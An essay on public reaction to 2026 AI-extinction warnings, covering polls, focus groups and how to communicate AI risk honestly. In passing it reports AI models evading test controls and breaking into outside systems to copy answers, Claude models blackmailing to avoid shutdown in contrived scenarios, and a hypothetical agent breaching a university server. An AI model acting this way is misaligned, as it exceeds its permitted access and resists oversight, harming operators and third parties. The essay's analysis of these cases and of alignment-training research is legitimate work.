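On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, after three years as a researcher there and at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly", he wrote, in a post that Harici (2026) reproduces. He accused both of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build a superintelligence that could improve itself. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives over 110 million views, but this isn't a count of people, because one person can view a post several times.

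Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", he wrote, and he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for making a superintelligence pursue the goals its makers intend, and was not clearly on track to find one. He considered the risk from existing models low, but people who read only the headline of PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) saw his estimate without that reassurance.

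Axios reported that many people took Hubinger's post for a blunder or for marketing, since Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public. But similar estimates had been public for years. Geoffrey Hinton had put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk as high as 20%. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include disasters short of extinction.

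Axios explains that inside an AI laboratory, a 10% chance of catastrophe can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. To everyone else, it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft will end in catastrophe. The public's reading seems fair, because passengers would not be more willing to board an aircraft if they learned that its engineers were very unsure of the figure.

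Amodei (2026) published his own proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on Saturday 12 September. He argued that companies must slow how quickly they make their models more capable, because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because OpenAI models had attacked Hugging Face that July. He worried that within six to 12 months, a more capable group of AI agents that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers.

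Amodei proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work at each company with much the same access as its employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. Democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He said none of this meant halting progress. He wanted companies to have time to make their models safe and evaluators time to check.

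Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed Anthropic's CEO the same day, according to Murphy (2026) in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Four days later, however, Huamani (2026) reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that some technology leaders bristled at the idea that their companies could not ensure safety on their own.

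These people risked different amounts, which helps in judging their sincerity but doesn't show whether their warnings are right. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he said. A company loses little by endorsing a slowdown that its rivals must join, and Amodei wrote that a coordinated one need not sacrifice commercial advantage. Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators, which OpenAI matched, is better evidence of sincerity, because the evaluators could report incidents that the company would rather hide.

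By early December, Amodei had published a second essay. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists its proposed principles for legislation, which include testing, audits and a speed limit on AI that improves itself (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). Anyone who doubts Amodei's sincerity can now watch whether Anthropic supports a bill that contains these principles.

### What Americans said that week

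The polling company Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for POLITICO between 13 and 15 September. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that another 22% saw a very small risk or none. The other 15% presumably gave no opinion.

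Landymore's title overstates the poll's finding, because the question was about the size of the risk, not how people felt. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) has the same fault in a milder form. The word "moderate" is also vague, since one respondent might consider Hubinger's 10% a moderate risk and another a significant one.

About half of respondents believed that AI leaders who warned of human extinction were sincere, while 26% thought the leaders were trying to make their products seem more powerful or important. Roughly a quarter chose neither explanation.

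On policy, 48% agreed that AI was already "good enough" and that companies should pause development to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted them to continue because of the benefits. At least 15% of respondents therefore saw a moderate or greater risk but did not choose a pause. Some of them may have wanted something between pausing and continuing. When Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four options later that month, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

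Donald Trump's and Kamala Harris's 2024 voters differed less than their leaders did. Among Trump voters, 60% said there was at least a moderate risk, compared with 70% of Harris voters. The gap was slightly wider on a pause, which 44% of Trump voters and 58% of Harris voters supported. Trump called the fear a hoax on 14 September, in the middle of the polling, so some of his voters answered before they could have heard him.

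### Did the warnings change opinion?

A single poll taken after the warnings can't show how much they changed people's minds, because nobody knows what the same people would have said a week earlier. Older polls provide only a rough comparison. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June. The table lists it with the other polls.

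| Poll | Date | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | October 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| The Argument | May–June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| POLITICO | September 2026 | The risk is at least significant | 37% |
| POLITICO | September 2026 | The risk is at least moderate | 63% |
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

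Different wording, and a sample of voters instead of all adults, probably explain much of the variation. Comparing the 27% with the 63% would suggest that belief in the danger more than doubled over the summer, but the same method would suggest that it halved between October and June, which is hard to believe.

Quinnipiac's polling is more useful because it included the same question before and after the warnings. In March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in September 53% did. The question can detect a shift in opinion, since the figure had risen by 11 points in the year to March, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). But the question is about daily life, so it could miss a rise in the fear of extinction.

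Even if the POLITICO question had also been asked a week earlier, any change in the answers would have had several possible causes, including Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay, Trump's posts and the extensive commentary on all three. It would also be hard to find a comparison group that had heard nothing, because one post had over 110 million views.

Jain's survey gives another reason for caution about what such beliefs mean. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Of the 27% of voters who thought extinction likely, all but about 2 percentage points did not name AI. So roughly one in 14 of those who expected extinction put AI in their top two, hardly more than among voters in general. The "don't care" in the title is misleading, because people can be concerned about AI without ranking it among their top two issues.

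### An incident persuaded people whom executives did not

The research firm Engagious had already tested how people respond to different evidence for the danger. It held two rounds of focus groups, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial as they listened to show their reaction to each part of a message.

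Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports how participants reacted to a script about AI. The script began with present problems such as lost jobs, data centres and harm to children, then covered catastrophes that AI might cause in future, and ended with proposals for regulation. In July, participants heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

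For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of the Hugging Face incident. In July, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test had got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broken into OpenAI and Hugging Face systems, mainly to find the test's answers. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called this a "warning shot" and said that capable agents could now take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

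Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says the future dangers no longer sounded like fearmongering.

This is interesting but weak evidence. Engagious does not say how many people took part, and focus groups are usually small. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds. For example, it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users didn't think applied to them, with the argument that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. An audience that had just heard a stronger argument about the present might have been more willing to accept one about the future. News coverage of AI had also changed by August. Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, so it can't separate these explanations.

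The firm was also looking for a message that would build support for regulation. It did test an optimistic script, and reports that participants found many of its arguments weak, but it doesn't say how hard it tried to make that script persuasive.

The split between liberals and conservatives in July might have had little to do with the three executives. Conservatives who felt comfortable with AI might have rejected the same warning from anyone. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest, according to Rutgers. By August 2026, Republicans were more confident than Democrats, at 56% to 44%.

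Whether or not they worried about catastrophe, participants in July supported all six policies in the script, including compulsory incident reporting and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. Campaigners who want only these measures may therefore not need to persuade anyone that AI could cause a catastrophe. A global halt to AI development would be much harder to justify without that belief.

### Does it hurt a warning to sound like a film?

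Participants who heard about the Hugging Face incident began to mention *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator*, *I, Robot*, *Mission: Impossible*, *Maximum Overdrive* and episodes of *Star Trek*. They found the danger more plausible, and Engagious describes them as seeing science fiction become "science reality". Their reaction is the opposite of what we would expect if resemblance to fiction discredited a warning.

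One possible explanation is that films like *2001* make it easy to imagine a computer that works around its supervisors but give viewers no reason to think it will happen. An executive's prediction gives a reason only to people who trust that executive. A documented break-in gives one to almost anybody, and the film then helps them see why the break-in matters.

The groups can't confirm this explanation because the August script acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction and Hollywood, which may be why participants started naming films. A researcher could test this by giving everyone the same account of the incident and mentioning Hollywood to only half of them.

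The resemblance may do more harm without a real case. In July, the script relied on executives' predictions of catastrophe and failed to convince conservatives. In January, Amodei had criticised the exaggerated language of similar warnings, the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026). His September essay gave the Hugging Face incident as one of two main reasons for slowing down.

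A true account can read like a novel. A reporter for Fortune (2026) who had printed out Hugging Face's report on the break-in wondered whether a neighbour was peering at "my strange, stapled sci-fi novel".

People can also draw the wrong lesson from the comparison. In *Maximum Overdrive*, machines come to life and attack people after a comet passes the Earth, which explains nothing about OpenAI's test. The machines in *The Terminator* are humanity's enemies, but the OpenAI models were cheating on an exam. HAL is closer, because it also did harm while pursuing a task. A friendly chatbot may reassure someone who expects a dangerous AI to hate people, even though its friendliness is a poor guide to what it would do to finish a difficult job.

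Films about machines with their own plans also leave out people using AI to harm humanity, which most Americans fear more. A Quinnipiac poll found that 52% were more concerned about this and 33% about AI agents harming humanity by themselves.

### Sincere but not trusted

In the same Quinnipiac poll, 45% of Americans said they had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, and 29% answered "not so much". Only 3% had a lot of trust. Yet about half of respondents in the POLITICO poll thought the leaders' warnings were genuine. If the two polls reached similar people, roughly a quarter of Americans or more must have thought the leaders were sincere but had little or no trust in them.

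People can believe a warning and still trust the person giving it less. Someone can believe a builder who says that his new block of flats might collapse, and trust him less because he keeps building it. People also tend to believe statements that seem to go against the speaker's interests. Any company would call its product safe, so a company's warning about its own product may sound more credible, unless the listener suspects that it is marketing.

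Many people who distrust AI companies still think the companies are trying to do some good. CBS News (2026) asked adults in May what the companies were trying to achieve by encouraging people to use AI. 78% said that one aim was more power for themselves, and 71% said that scientific and medical advances were an aim, so at least 49% must have said yes to both.

People seem more inclined to believe scientists, though the evidence for this is thinner. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter control of AI, found that Americans would rather have scientific bodies and regulators than companies make decisions about advanced AI. But people may want someone to make decisions without believing that person's forecasts. It is also unclear whether this goodwill extends to scientists like Hubinger, who work for the companies, or Coxon, who had just left one.

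A survey experiment could test whose warnings people believe by attributing the same warning to a company head, a former employee, a university professor or a senator. Engagious compared warnings from executives with an incident, so we can't tell from its groups whether conservatives would have believed a different speaker.

People have doubts about the government too. In the August focus groups, one liberal woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" CBS News found that two-thirds of Americans did not expect government policy to ensure that AI is used appropriately. In March, 74% told Quinnipiac University that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier, and 76% said businesses were not open enough about how they used it. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that Americans also have little confidence in either party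 to manage AI, based on the October poll by the Associated Press and NORC.

Despite this distrust, 86% of people in Quinnipiac's September poll supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. People disagree more about who should oversee AI. When Fox News asked voters in December 2025, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The industry came first partly because the poll split government into three options, which together received 61%.

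Low trust in government also limits how much officials can reassure people. Someone who distrusts both AI companies and politicians has no more reason to believe Trump's assurance that the danger is a hoax than Amodei's warning that it is real.

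## How to speak honestly about AI risk

People who distrust both AI companies and politicians have to learn about AI's dangers from others, often researchers, journalists or campaigners. These communicators can mislead an audience without saying anything false, by choosing which facts to mention. They also have to decide how much doubt to admit when experts' estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI range from almost zero to 99%.

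### Candour, selective emphasis and manipulation

A candid speaker tells people what she believes about a danger, why she believes it and how sure she is. Selective emphasis means making some true points and leaving out others, which everybody does because nobody can cover all the dangers of AI at once. Manipulation means influencing people by getting around their judgement, for example by giving them a false impression or rushing them into a decision.

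Suppose a journalist reports that a chatbot told a tester how to make a poison. She can leave out the chatbot's price without misleading anyone, but if she leaves out that the tester needed 400 attempts, readers will assume that anyone could get the answer in a minute. A useful test is whether readers would feel tricked, or change their minds, if they learned what she had left out.

Fear is a reasonable response to accurate news of a serious danger, so frightening people is not manipulative in itself. But if campaigners make up a deadline and put a countdown to it on a petition page, they are using fear to rush people into signing without considering whether it would help.

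### The campaigner who talks only about jobs

Suppose a campaigner thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone, and she wants an international limit on how powerful new models can be. She has seen the ranking of 18 messages in which jobs came first and extinction last, so her leaflets, speeches and website mention only jobs.

The best defence of the campaigner is that everything she says is true, and people can judge the reasons she gives without knowing her motives. A cyclist who wants fewer cars on his street doesn't deceive the parents next door by talking to them about asthma. Likewise, if an office clerk will lose her job to new models, she has a good reason to want slower development, whatever the campaigner privately fears. And if the campaigner is right about extinction, losing the vote to make her leaflet more complete could be a terrible mistake.

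The best argument against the campaigner is that the clerk may misunderstand what she is supporting. A limit on new models wouldn't stop the clerk's employer from replacing her with software that already exists. If the campaigner knows this, she is offering the clerk a bad reason to sign.

The two women want different things, even if the limit would protect the clerk's job. If the AI companies offered to pay every displaced worker a full wage for life in exchange for governments dropping the limit, the clerk might gladly accept, but the campaigner would have to refuse. The clerk would then discover that the campaign had never been mainly about her job. The cyclist's neighbours, by contrast, can see that he rides a bicycle and can guess his motive from that.

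The campaigner is also keeping quiet about a danger she thinks has a one-in-ten chance of killing the clerk, so the argument for a duty to warn applies fully to her.

The case against her seems stronger if she talks only about jobs. She could still open her leaflets with jobs rather than extinction wherever the limit would protect them, and add one sentence: "Some of us also want this limit because we think AI could eventually kill everyone." She should say the same to anyone who asks, and shouldn't use jobs to argue for measures that wouldn't help workers. The extra sentence might lose her some signatures, but mostly from people who wouldn't have signed if they had known what the campaign was for.

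Some campaigners are already open about their concerns. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, runs Evitable, a non-profit that aims to help society confront the risks of AI. Krueger (2026) argues that reducing the risk of extinction "ought to be an overriding priority", so Evitable's supporters can easily find out what worries him most.

Someone less worried about extinction could honestly hand out the same leaflet. She might agree with an article from the American think tank Brookings that policymakers should spend most of their time on more urgent risks while making sure they understand existential risk.

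### What the FrameWorks Institute tested

The FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit, tests ways of talking about social issues. In *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), its researchers looked for messages that would help people see how AI can reproduce society's biases.

The research covered 8,255 people in the United States. Of these, 7,867 took part in three survey experiments, and the rest gave interviews, joined focus groups or answered a pilot survey. The researchers say the testing ran from December 2022 to August 2024, but they also say the survey experiments took place between July 2022 and March 2023. If those earlier dates are right, nearly all the participants answered before ChatGPT's launch or within four months after it.

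In the experiments, each person read one of 32 short messages, or none, and then rated statements about AI. The table shows, for some of the messages, how much readers' ratings differed from those of people who read no message.

| Message | Statement people rated | Change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Biased data produces biased results (two versions) | AI is unbiased | About −3% for each |
| People are involved at every stage of AI (two versions) | AI doesn't need humans | −4.4% and −6.2% |
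| AI "amplifies" society's biases | AI is unbiased | −4.0% |
| AI "amplifies" society's biases | Biased AI causes harm | +3.6% |
| AI "echoes" society's biases | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.8% |
| AI "echoes" the interests of the powerful | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.5% |

These effects are small. The echo metaphor had no detectable effect until the researchers added that AI echoes the interests of people in power. The percentages are also hard to interpret because the FrameWorks Institute does not publish the comparison group's scores. If that group averaged 60 out of 100, a rise of 6.5% would be about four points.

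Some messages nearly gave people the answers to the survey questions. For instance, people read in one message that biased results cause real harm, mostly to Black, Brown and low-income communities, and then answered a question about whether biased AI can harm racial minorities. Part of the rise may have come only from people remembering what they had just read.

Chance may also explain some of the results. With 32 messages and at least five sets of questions, the researchers could make at least 160 comparisons, and about eight would probably look significant even if no message had any effect. Unlike Hoes and Gilardi, they do not describe any adjustment for this.

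The FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a toolkit for campaigners, says that presenting AI as a matter of power increases support for regulation and oversight. However, the published charts are about understanding, and none shows a rise in support for regulation.

Testing a message on the public doesn't check whether it is true. One recommended example describes software that health insurers use to estimate patients' needs from their past spending. According to the example, lower spending means higher risk, so the software labels Black patients high-risk and they miss out on extra care. This appears to be backwards. In the best-known case, reported by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues in *Science* in 2019, less money had been spent on Black patients, so the software rated them as needing less help than equally ill white patients. Focus groups discussed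 a version of the example, but the mistake still reached the final brief.

### Telling people that AI is not conscious

The FrameWorks Institute advises communicators to distinguish AI from human intelligence by explaining that AI has no awareness or consciousness. In interviews and focus groups, this seemed to reassure people who had said that AI thinks for itself and might one day "take over". The researchers count that as a success because they consider it a misconception that AI is an intelligent being that threatens our existence.

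This is good advice for talking about biased software. Someone who thinks a benefits agency's computer has a mind may treat its decisions as expert judgement, when it is only repeating a pattern in old decisions. The researchers warn that the advice can backfire by making AI seem as objective as a calculator, so they recommend also explaining that people produce the data.

The advice works less well for the risk of losing control of AI, because that risk doesn't depend on consciousness. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did not have to be aware of anything to break into its systems. A person who concludes that AI can't get out of control because it isn't conscious has drawn the wrong lesson.

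The toolkit's recommended definition of AI has a similar gap. It describes AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data and uses them to make predictions or support decisions. This covers a program that scores loan applications, but not an agent that writes code and logs in to other computers. The FrameWorks Institute released the toolkit on 10 August 2026, weeks after such agents broke into Hugging Face.

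The toolkit also tells communicators not to describe AI as if it had intentions, motivations or agency of its own. Writers can usually follow this advice by describing behaviour. "The agent broke into a server and copied the answers" makes no claim about feelings. But a writer who refused to say the agent did anything would have to write "OpenAI broke into Hugging Face", which suggests somebody at OpenAI ordered the attack.

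The advice to mention the people who build AI works for both kinds of risk. Somebody chose the data for the benefits software, and somebody at OpenAI ran the test without the usual safeguards. Mentioning them tells readers who could have prevented the harm. However, the researchers go from saying that people build AI to saying that people control it, which doesn't follow.

This advice could therefore inform people or mislead them, depending on which dangers are real. The experiments could not determine that, and none of the survey questions in the FrameWorks Institute's supplement covered extinction or loss of control. An organisation that feared an AI takeover could run the same focus groups, count the same reassurance as a failure and recommend the opposite wording.

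### Does admitting doubt cost trust?

Communicators may leave out their doubts for fear of losing the audience's trust. When the doubts are about numbers, the loss seems to be small. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one experiment on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration. Some saw a range around the figure, while others read a verbal statement that it was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

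Admitting that experts disagree seems riskier than putting numbers on uncertainty. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed earlier experiments in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (2020). They found that error ranges and probabilities tended to have good effects or none, but reports of disagreement among scientists more often had bad effects, such as making people doubt the science.

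Statisticians can calculate the range around an unemployment figure because they know how many people they surveyed, but nobody can do this for the chance of extinction from AI. Readers learn little from a range of almost zero to 99% except that the experts disagree about the argument. The encouraging findings about numerical ranges may therefore not apply to AI.

Communicators may lose some trust by mentioning that experts disagree about AI risk, but hiding the disagreement gives people a false idea of what experts think. Explaining what the disagreement is about, such as whether engineers will be able to correct their mistakes as AI becomes more capable, helps readers judge the argument for themselves. Quoting one expert who is terrified and one who is relaxed is less helpful, because it suggests that experts are evenly split and that nobody is in between.

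Vague words don't tell readers how worried a speaker is. The statement that AI "could" kill everyone is true whether the chance is one in a million or one in two. A campaigner who thinks the chance is 10% can give that figure and add that the median answer in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%. Her audience then learns her opinion and that she is more pessimistic than the typical researcher surveyed.

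### Rewriting an alarming news story

These choices are easier to see in a particular story. Suppose a newspaper prints the headline "ROGUE AI ESCAPES LAB AND GOES ON THE ATTACK" above a picture of a metal skeleton with red eyes. The invented story begins:

Honest writing about AI risk separates what happened from what might happen next. Suppose a news story says that a terrifying AI has broken free of its creators and attacked a university, and that experts fear the next one could be unstoppable. A more honest version would describe what the system did, what harm followed, and what its developers had intended. It would say the system escaped their control only if the evidence showed that. It would also name the experts, give their reasons for concern, and state how uncertain their predictions are. If the evidence points to a serious danger, the story should say so plainly.

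The reporter's notes are more informative. The company Larkfield was testing whether an AI agent could solve 50 programming problems. Larkfield meant to keep the test computer off the internet, but an engineer had opened a connection to install an update and forgotten to close it. The agent, which had instructions to get the highest score it could, found the connection, guessed a weak password on a server at the University of Marbury and copied a file of answers. Nobody was watching at the time, but staff noticed six hours later and switched the agent off without difficulty.

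The rewrite should start with what happened. The agent copied some answers and Larkfield switched it off the same day, but "escapes" suggests that it wanted to be free and is still at large. The headline "AI agent broke out of a test and into a university server" is accurate. It is still alarming, as it should be, because the break-in was real.

Next, the reporter should explain who was responsible. Larkfield left the connection open and had nobody watching, and the original story leaves out both facts. But the reporter also has to say that nobody told the agent to break in, or readers may think an employee was using it to hack the university.

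The hardest part is explaining what the incident shows, which is that an agent trying to get a high score may break into an outside computer without anyone asking it to. It doesn't show that the agent wanted freedom, or that a future one would be unstoppable. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in research that describes AI in human terms, recommends that researchers who propose an explanation also write down a competing one and a prediction that could prove their own wrong. Here, the agent may have treated the open connection as a permitted part of the test. If so, it will probably stay off the internet when its instructions forbid outside connections. Larkfield could repeat the test with that instruction added. Until then, the reporter should say that nobody knows why the agent did it.

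Some reporters have misrepresented AI research by presenting a hypothesis as a finding. In tests with invented scenarios, some of Anthropic's Claude models resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concluded that gaps in the models' safety training were largely responsible. It added that Claude had "most likely" learned what to expect of an AI from science fiction. Euronews left out "most likely" in its headline, *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (Leistner, 2026). Silicon Canals, a technology news site, had also presented science fiction as a proven cause, and corrected its article on 3 October 2026.

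Fortune (2025) was more careful with another of Anthropic's tests. It reported that most models took actions that led to an executive's death in an invented scenario, and that Anthropic called the set-up "extremely contrived" and did not think anyone would use current models that way. Readers need to know about the worrying result, but without Anthropic's caveat they might think the test described an ordinary office.

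The original story's line about machines that "may soon turn on humanity" confuses two forecasts, one about more break-ins and one about human extinction. More break-ins are fairly likely, since OpenAI's models had already done something similar and companies continue to test agents. But one break-in provides little evidence about the chance of extinction. Bareis and colleagues, who reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers, describe the idea that AI could outgrow human control as "highly contested". The reporter can say this briefly and give the survey figure.

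Finally, the story should tell readers what they can do. Research on health campaigns suggests that a frightening message works better when it includes an action people can manage, but a reporter shouldn't invent one. Most readers don't have to do anything about a break-in at Marbury. Marbury's staff and students should change their passwords, and anyone who wants a say can respond to a government consultation. The story should also drop the picture of the skeleton, as critics of robot pictures would advise. A diagram of the route from the test computer to the server could replace it.

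The new version might read:

> **AI agent broke out of a test and into a university server**
>
> An AI agent broke into a server at the University of Marbury on Tuesday and copied a file of test answers. Larkfield, the company testing it, had left the test computer connected to the internet by mistake, and nobody was watching. No one had told the agent to break in. Staff switched it off six hours later, and it did not resist. Larkfield does not know why the agent used the connection. It plans to repeat the test with clear instructions to stay off the internet. OpenAI models broke into another company's systems during a test in July 2026. Researchers disagree about whether more capable systems could escape human control for good. When a 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, the middle answer was 5%. Some experts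 put it near zero and others far higher. The university has asked staff and students to change their passwords. Until 30 April, the public can comment on a government plan to make companies report such incidents.

Many people will see only the headline on a phone, so it has to be accurate without the paragraphs below it.

### Could frightening stories make AI itself more dangerous?

Some researchers worry that language models, which are trained on text from the internet, could learn to behave badly from stories about AI that does. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch and had them choose between a good and a harmful action in thousands of scenarios. The ordinary model chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Adding text about badly behaved AI, equal to about 1% of the training data, raised this to 51%, though only on questions that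 matched the added text. Removing most text about AI lowered it to 31%, and adding text about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%. But after all the models were trained further as assistants, the one given extra hostile text chose harmful actions less often than the ordinary one. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effects of such text tended to disappear after a model learned to reason, and did not carry over to more realistic tasks. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) used documents to teach a model a set of trading rules. It followed them 90% of the time, but changing 2% of its later training examples to favour profit cut this to 13%. Good examples can still help. Kutasov and colleagues reduced blackmail in tests from 65% to 19% with documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AI. Alexander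 Turner, a DeepMind researcher who studies the problem, told Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* that it was still "pretty hypothetical", although he thinks the mechanism is probably real. None of this gives a journalist or novelist much reason to write differently. Tice and colleagues found a larger and more lasting effect when they added about 500 million tokens (words or parts of words) of hostile text late in training, but a 1,000-token article is one 500,000th of that. The group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about dangerous AI, likewise calls its own writing "a drop in the ocean" in AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. The group has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its proposed remedy is sensible. If the effect turns out to matter, AI companies can filter their training data or add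 better examples without anyone having to stop warning the public.
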